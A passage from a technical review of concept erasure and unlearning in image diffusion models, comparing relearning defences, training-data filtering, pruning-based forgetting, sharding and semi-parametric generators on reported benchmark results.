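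where $\theta_t$ is the model after $t$ steps of relearning and $\theta_f$ is the best fit to the forget data. A higher score is meant to indicate better protection, but it mixes the starting point with the speed. If one model's excess loss goes 8, 4, 2, 1 and another's goes 4, 3.5, 3, 2.5, the first scores 15 and the second 13. Yet the first has nearly relearned the class by the end and the second hasn't. A badly damaged model can also score well, much as gradient ascent did in the MNIST test.

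Their defence combines training on the retained classes with weak gradient ascent, and at each step mixes a little random noise into the weights:

$$\theta_{k+1}=\alpha\,\theta_k+(1-\alpha)\,\xi-\eta\,g_r+c\,\eta\,g_f .$$

Here $\xi$ is a fresh set of random starting weights, $\alpha$ is close to 1 and $c$ is less than 1. The noise is supposed to return the model to a state from which training is slow. Plain gradient descent is slow when the loss curves much more steeply in some directions than in others. With curvatures of 10 and 0.1, a step size of 0.1 corrects the steep direction in a single step but closes only 1% of the remaining distance per step in the flat one.

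On classifiers, the defence lengthened relearning and kept accuracy close to that of a retrained model. On Stable Diffusion, it made relearning slightly faster. Adding the full version to ESD lowered the score for relearning nudity from 538 to 517, and adding it to SalUn lowered the score from 530 to 507. Tran and Woo acknowledge this and suggest that the optimiser, Adam, is responsible. That makes sense, because Adam adjusts the step size for each weight separately, which counteracts much of the effect of the noise. But people normally train diffusion models with Adam or a similar optimiser, so a defence that works only against plain gradient descent isn't much use here. The models with the defence also produced less nudity than those with ESD or SalUn alone, which shows that a model can suppress a concept better and still relearn it more easily.

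After nudity is erased, a model can relearn it easily, partly because it retains related harmless concepts, such as skin. *Meta-Unlearning on Diffusion Models* (2024) describes a way to prepare the model so that training it on the erased concept also destroys those related concepts. This may deter someone who wants a working model, but they can download another copy if theirs is damaged.

Aladawi, Alam and Karray (2026), in *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, add a short round of training after erasure, meant to protect the result from later updates. In this round, they remove the part of each gradient that lies in directions associated with visually similar concepts. The round takes about six minutes, compared with about two hours for meta-unlearning. They tested the method by training the models on unrelated images and checking periodically whether the erased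 concept had come back.

The defence's effect depended on the concept. After ESD-u had erased Van Gogh's style, further training brought it back in up to 71.4% of images without the defence and 28.6% with it, just under the 30% that counted as a return. Most of the Van Gogh percentages appear to be counts out of 21 images, so one more image in his style would have passed that threshold. With the defence, golf balls still came back after ESD-u, but at the fourth checkpoint instead of the first. After ESD-x, they came back at the fourth checkpoint with or without the defence.

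For golf balls, protecting against similar-looking objects, such as pearls and eggs, worked better than protecting against other sports balls. Aladawi and colleagues say in one place that their method guarantees later training can't undo the erasure, but the golf ball results contradict this. The projection applies only to the developer's own training steps, and whoever updates the model next can train without it. The tests also left out the harder case of training the model on golf balls.

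### Who holds the weights

How much a residual trace matters depends on who can access the model. When a company runs the model on its own servers, users can only send prompts and receive images. The company can filter both, and can fix the model when a prompt gets through. Most of the tests above require access to the weights or activations, which these users don't have. The harm people worry about also comes from the images, so a company that reliably prevents them can reasonably argue that suppression is enough.

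Bogen and colleagues agree that suppressing a model's outputs may be enough under some laws. They suggest that this could depend on whether the material appears only under unusual or hostile use. But if a law requires a company to remove data from the training set, suppressing outputs probably doesn't comply. They mention child sexual abuse material as a case where removal may be necessary, though still not sufficient. In Europe, lawyers are still debating whether the right to erasure of personal data applies to trained models.

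Keeping the model private doesn't guarantee that the class stays suppressed either, because companies keep training their models. Suriyakumar and colleagues trained on ordinary images chosen at random, much as an engineer might when improving a product. A company that relies on suppression should therefore repeat its forgetting tests after every update. Letting customers train their own versions gives them some of the access that public weights would.

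Suppression offers much less protection once the weights are public. Anyone can remove a filter or a forget vector, an ordinary update can accidentally undo some changes to the weights, and the developer can't recall the copies. Publishing an altered model alongside the original can also reveal which concepts the developer erased, as Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Your Unlearning Gives You Away* by examining the differences between the two. That is a problem for someone who asked for their likeness to be removed in private.

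Suppression still has some value in a public model, since many people will run it unchanged and won't get the images by accident. Removal would offer more protection, but a model can learn a missing class quickly. The MNIST reference model was trained without any 1s, and after brief training on 20 examples it generated little else. Photographs of a celebrity are easy to find, so even complete removal may only delay someone determined to restore that person. Removal should help most where examples are hard to get or illegal to possess.

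## Is it better to leave the class out from the start?

If a developer could delete every image of a class before training, the model would retain nothing from those images and would be equivalent to the retrained reference model. But this requires a perfect filter, and the model could still learn to generate the class from the rest of its training data. Another option is to design the model so that its operator can remove a class later.

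### What filters miss

Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, tested more than 20 automatic ways of finding pictures of children in image collections. The best found 94% of them. If 5% of a billion training images showed the class, a filter with that detection rate would still miss three million.

Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues (2024), in *Opt-In Art*, tried to train a text-to-image model without any art. They started with a collection of photographs and removed those whose captions contained art-related words, then those that CLIP scored as similar to art-related terms. In samples of 10,000 images that they checked by hand, the number showing art fell from 315 before filtering to about 70 after. Most of the remaining art was sculptures, logos and installations. They found no paintings in the filtered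 sample, but up to about 2,700 could have remained in the full set of 9.1 million images (at 95% confidence).

The filter also threw away about a fifth of the collection, although only 3% of it showed any art. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026) likewise criticizes simple filters because they often discard vast amounts of data, lower image quality and still miss much of the target.

Filtering the images isn't enough if other parts of the model were already trained on the class. Developers usually train only the denoiser from scratch and reuse a text encoder and an image decoder that somebody else trained, and Creţu and colleagues did this too. Ren and colleagues trained their own image decoder. They also used a text encoder trained only on text instead of CLIP's, which was trained on images as well.

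### What a filtered model can still draw

Image generators can combine things that appear only separately in their training data, so a model trained without pictures of unicorns may still be able to generate one from horses and horns. Creţu and colleagues therefore argue that a filter has to remove at least one of the components as well as the combination. They removed pictures of children and, for ethical and legal reasons, tested the model with a harmless combination, a child wearing glasses. Filtering made such pictures harder to generate, but at most 12 prompts were enough to produce one with high probability.

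A modest drop in the share of unwanted images does little to stop someone who can keep trying. If the share falls from 50% to 20%, that person needs 14 attempts instead of 5 for a 95% chance of getting at least one unwanted image. A filter has to make the share very small before it offers much protection.

Broader filters work better but remove more of what people want. Creţu and colleagues cite an earlier model whose developers had filtered out all people and then couldn't get it to draw any. The narrower filter that Creţu and colleagues used still left models with more trouble drawing playgrounds and made them less likely to produce a young woman when prompted for "mother".

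A model trained without the class can also learn it later. For each of 17 artists, Ren and colleagues trained a small adapter for their art-free model on 9 to 50 paintings. Paid online workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk compared the results with those of Stable Diffusion 1.4, prompted with the artist's name, and 76.2% preferred the adapter's version of the style, even though Ren and colleagues estimate that Stable Diffusion's training data included more than 191 million images containing art. Training on that art still helped somewhat, since a style-copying method built on Stable Diffusion beat the adapter in most comparisons. Creţu and colleagues likewise found that further training can introduce a class even after perfect filtering, so filtering can't stop someone who has the weights and some examples from teaching the model the class.

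### Stable Diffusion 2.1

The developers of Stable Diffusion 2.1 filtered its training data for nudity. Heng and Soh compared it with version 1.4, before and after applying Selective Amnesia. The table gives the number of exposed body parts NudeNet detected. The middle column leaves out armpits, bellies and feet, which make up more than half of the I2P detections.

| Model | I2P prompts | I2P, without armpits, bellies and feet | "A photo of a naked person" |
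|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1.4 | 809 | 385 | 3,845 |
| Version 2.1, filtered data | 555 | 210 | 2,785 |
| Version 1.4 after Selective Amnesia | 292 | 118 | 768 |

The filtered model had 31% fewer detections than version 1.4 on the I2P prompts, compared with 64% fewer after Selective Amnesia. On the explicit prompt, the reductions were 28% and 80%. The filtered model had fewer detections than Selective Amnesia in one of NudeNet's nine categories, 14 against 16, but Heng and Soh found that six of the 16 were false alarms.

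This doesn't show that forgetting a class works better than never learning it, because version 2.1 did learn it. Its filter removed only images that an automatic detector scored as highly likely to be unsafe, so milder or misjudged ones stayed in. The two versions also use different text encoders, which could explain part of the difference in results. A fairer test would train the same model twice, once with the filter and once without, and apply Selective Amnesia to the unfiltered copy.

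The gap may be wider on the explicit prompt because Selective Amnesia trained the model to respond to the word "naked" with pictures of clothed people. Filtering only makes nude images rarer in training and doesn't teach the model another response to the word. A developer could combine the two approaches by filtering the data first and then training the model to draw something else.

### How close later forgetting comes to retraining

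Filtering out every example of a class is easy in a small, labeled dataset, so researchers can compare a model that forgot the class after training with one that never saw it. Tai and colleagues made this comparison for PruneForget, which shrinks a model and makes it forget a class in the same process.

Ordinary pruning ranks groups of weights by importance and deletes the lowest. PruneForget first measures how much more each group matters to the forget class than to the others:

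$$S=\sqrt{\frac{\|\nabla\mathcal L_f\|^2}{\|\nabla\mathcal L_r\|^2}},\qquad S'=1+\frac{S}{\mathrm{median}(S)},\qquad I'=\frac{I}{S'} .$$

Here $\mathcal L_f$ measures how far the model's predictions for forget-class images are from random noise, $\mathcal L_r$ is the ordinary loss on the retained classes, and $I$ is the usual importance. Suppose one group has an importance of 6 and an $S'$ of 3, and a second has an importance of 4 and an $S'$ of 1.5. Ordinary pruning would delete the second group. PruneForget changes the importances to 2 and 2.7, so it deletes the first.

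The smaller model then trains on the retained classes, with occasional gradient ascent on the forget class. The ascent stops once the error on that class passes a limit. On CIFAR-10, pruning reduced the model from 36 million weights to 14 million.

Averaged over five classes, PruneForget reached an unlearning accuracy of 98.26%, compared with 98.39% for a model retrained without the class and then pruned. Its FID was 16.92, compared with 16.73 for the retrained model. PruneForget took 26,254 seconds instead of 398,622, making it about fifteen times faster, though Tai and colleagues describe the speedup only as more than tenfold. The speedup depends on how long the retrained model trains. Zheng and colleagues, from the same department, retrained a CIFAR-10 diffusion model in 145,601 seconds. With that training time and the same pruning stage, PruneForget would be about six times faster.

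The close match is weak evidence that PruneForget's forgetting steps work, because the version without them also came within half a point of the reference. ImageNet is a better test. There, pruning DiT-XL/2 without those steps gave an unlearning accuracy of only 4.4%, while PruneForget reached 100% on all five classes and raised FID only from 12.7 to 13.5. When prompted for the forgotten animal, the model produced noise.

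Applying SFR-on before pruning gave only 6.6%, presumably because the training after pruning brought the class back. Applying it after pruning gave 100%, but with an average FID of 118. A developer who plans to compress a model should therefore repeat the forgetting tests after compression. The ImageNet experiment has no model retrained without the class for comparison, and the scores on both datasets leave open whether PruneForget's models would relearn the class faster than a model that had never seen it.

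### Training on separate shards

An earlier way to prepare for deletion is to split the training data into shards and train a separate model on each. Zheng and colleagues credit this idea to Bourtoule and colleagues (2021). With ten shards, deleting one photograph means discarding or retraining only one of the ten small models.

Whole classes are harder to delete this way. If the developer assigns images to shards at random, every shard contains some dogs, so the developer has to discard all ten models. Giving each class its own shard solves that problem, but each model then learns from a tenth of the data, and the dog model can't benefit from any features that dogs share with cats.

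Combining the models is also difficult. Ten classifiers can vote on what a picture shows, but averaging ten generated pictures would give a blur. Heng and Soh point out that sharding also requires control over the original training. It can't help with a model already trained in the usual way.

### A generator that consults its training images

The *semi-parametric models* that Zheng and colleagues introduced in 2026 keep a single network but make it rely on stored training images. When a user requests a cat, the system passes some stored pictures of cats through the network along with the noisy image. In the middle of the denoiser, the features $z$ of each patch of the noisy image give way to a weighted average of the stored patches' features $s_i$:

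$$z_{\text{new}}=\sum_i\alpha(z,s_i)\,W s_i,\qquad \sum_i\alpha(z,s_i)=1 .$$

The matrix $W$ is learned, and $\alpha$ weights the stored patches according to $z$. During training, the sum leaves out the picture the network is denoising, so the network has to learn from other examples.

To delete cats, the operator replaces the supplied cat pictures with pictures of another class, such as airplanes. This takes less than a second and doesn't change the weights.

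This approach works only if the network uses the pictures. The stored examples also have class labels, and Zheng and colleagues found that the network could ignore the pictures and learn what to draw from the label alone. Their remedy, *label permutation*, shuffles the label numbers at every training step. A cat might be class 3 in one step and class 7 in the next, so the network has to use the pictures to work out what to draw.

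| Forget class | Unlearning accuracy, no shuffling | Unlearning accuracy, shuffling | FID, no shuffling | FID, shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automobile | 98.9% | 99.9% | 4.7 | 7.8 |
| Cat | 96.1% | 99.2% | 4.5 | 7.7 |
| Dog | 16.2% | 99.8% | 4.4 | 6.6 |
| Horse | 39.0% | 99.8% | 4.7 | 7.2 |
| Truck | 98.1% | 99.6% | 4.7 | 7.7 |

Without shuffling, the model still drew dogs in 84% of images after the operator removed the dog pictures. Shuffling fixed this but made FID worse by two or three points. A high score is weak evidence that a model depends on its stored pictures, because the version without shuffling scored above 96% on three of the five classes.

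With shuffling, the model nearly matched a semi-parametric model retrained without the class. Its unlearning accuracy was within 0.1 points for every class, and its FID was within 0.5. Retraining took about 25 hours.

Zheng and colleagues also report that their method is much closer to its reference than Selective Amnesia, SalUn and SFR-on are to theirs, but part of the difference may come from sample size. The FID scores for the three older methods again match those of Huang and colleagues, who used 1,000 images per class. Zheng and colleagues generated 5,000 for their own models.

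Deletion is fast, but every image takes longer to generate:

| Stored images consulted | FID | Time for 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary diffusion model) | 7.28 | 42 s |
| 10 | 7.71 | 52 s |
| 20 | 7.30 | 63 s |
| 50 | 7.17 | 101 s |
| 100 | 7.09 | 173 s |
| 1,024 | 7.04 | 1,486 s |

Twenty stored images are enough to match the ordinary model's quality, but generating 1,000 images then takes 21 seconds longer. The extra time would add up to one 25-hour retraining run after about 4.3 million images. SalUn took only 493 seconds in the same comparison, and the extra generation time would exceed that after about 23,000 images. For a busy service that rarely deletes anything, altering the weights would take less computation.

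The weights were still trained on the deleted class, so someone who has them could perhaps get dogs again by supplying dog pictures. That might also work with the retrained model, since it is trained to copy whatever class it receives. Giving dog pictures to both models would show whether the first is better at generating dogs. Zheng and colleagues tested generation only on CIFAR-10. Removing a concept from a model that takes prompts would be harder, because someone would have to find every stored image that shows it.

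### Which approach suits which request

If the developer knows the class before training, filtering it out of the data is usually worth doing, especially if the model's weights will be public. Filtering works best when the class is rare and easy to recognise. Ren and colleagues estimate that removing all art from Stable Diffusion 1.4's training data would have discarded about a third of the images. The developer should still test the finished model for the class and suppress whatever remains.

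Filtering is a poor fit for a request that arrives after release because, as Bui and colleagues point out, it means training again from scratch. Training Stable Diffusion 1.4 took 150,000 GPU-hours, about 17 years on a single GPU. Even the art-free model, trained on far less data, took 11,432 GPU-hours. Altering the existing weights is the realistic choice, provided the company runs the model itself and can replace it. Tests of the altered model should cover many random starting points, since *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* reports that an erased concept can return from some starting noise without any specially crafted prompt.

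When removal requests keep coming, each change to the weights adds to the damage from earlier ones. UCE kept good image quality after erasing 100 artists but lost it by 500. Semi-parametric models avoid this because deletion doesn't change the weights. Zheng and colleagues removed five CIFAR-10 classes at once without changing their sample images of the other five. No such design exists yet for large text-to-image models, so a company can instead suppress each concept as the request arrives, keep a list, and filter everything on the list out of the data for the next model it trains from scratch.
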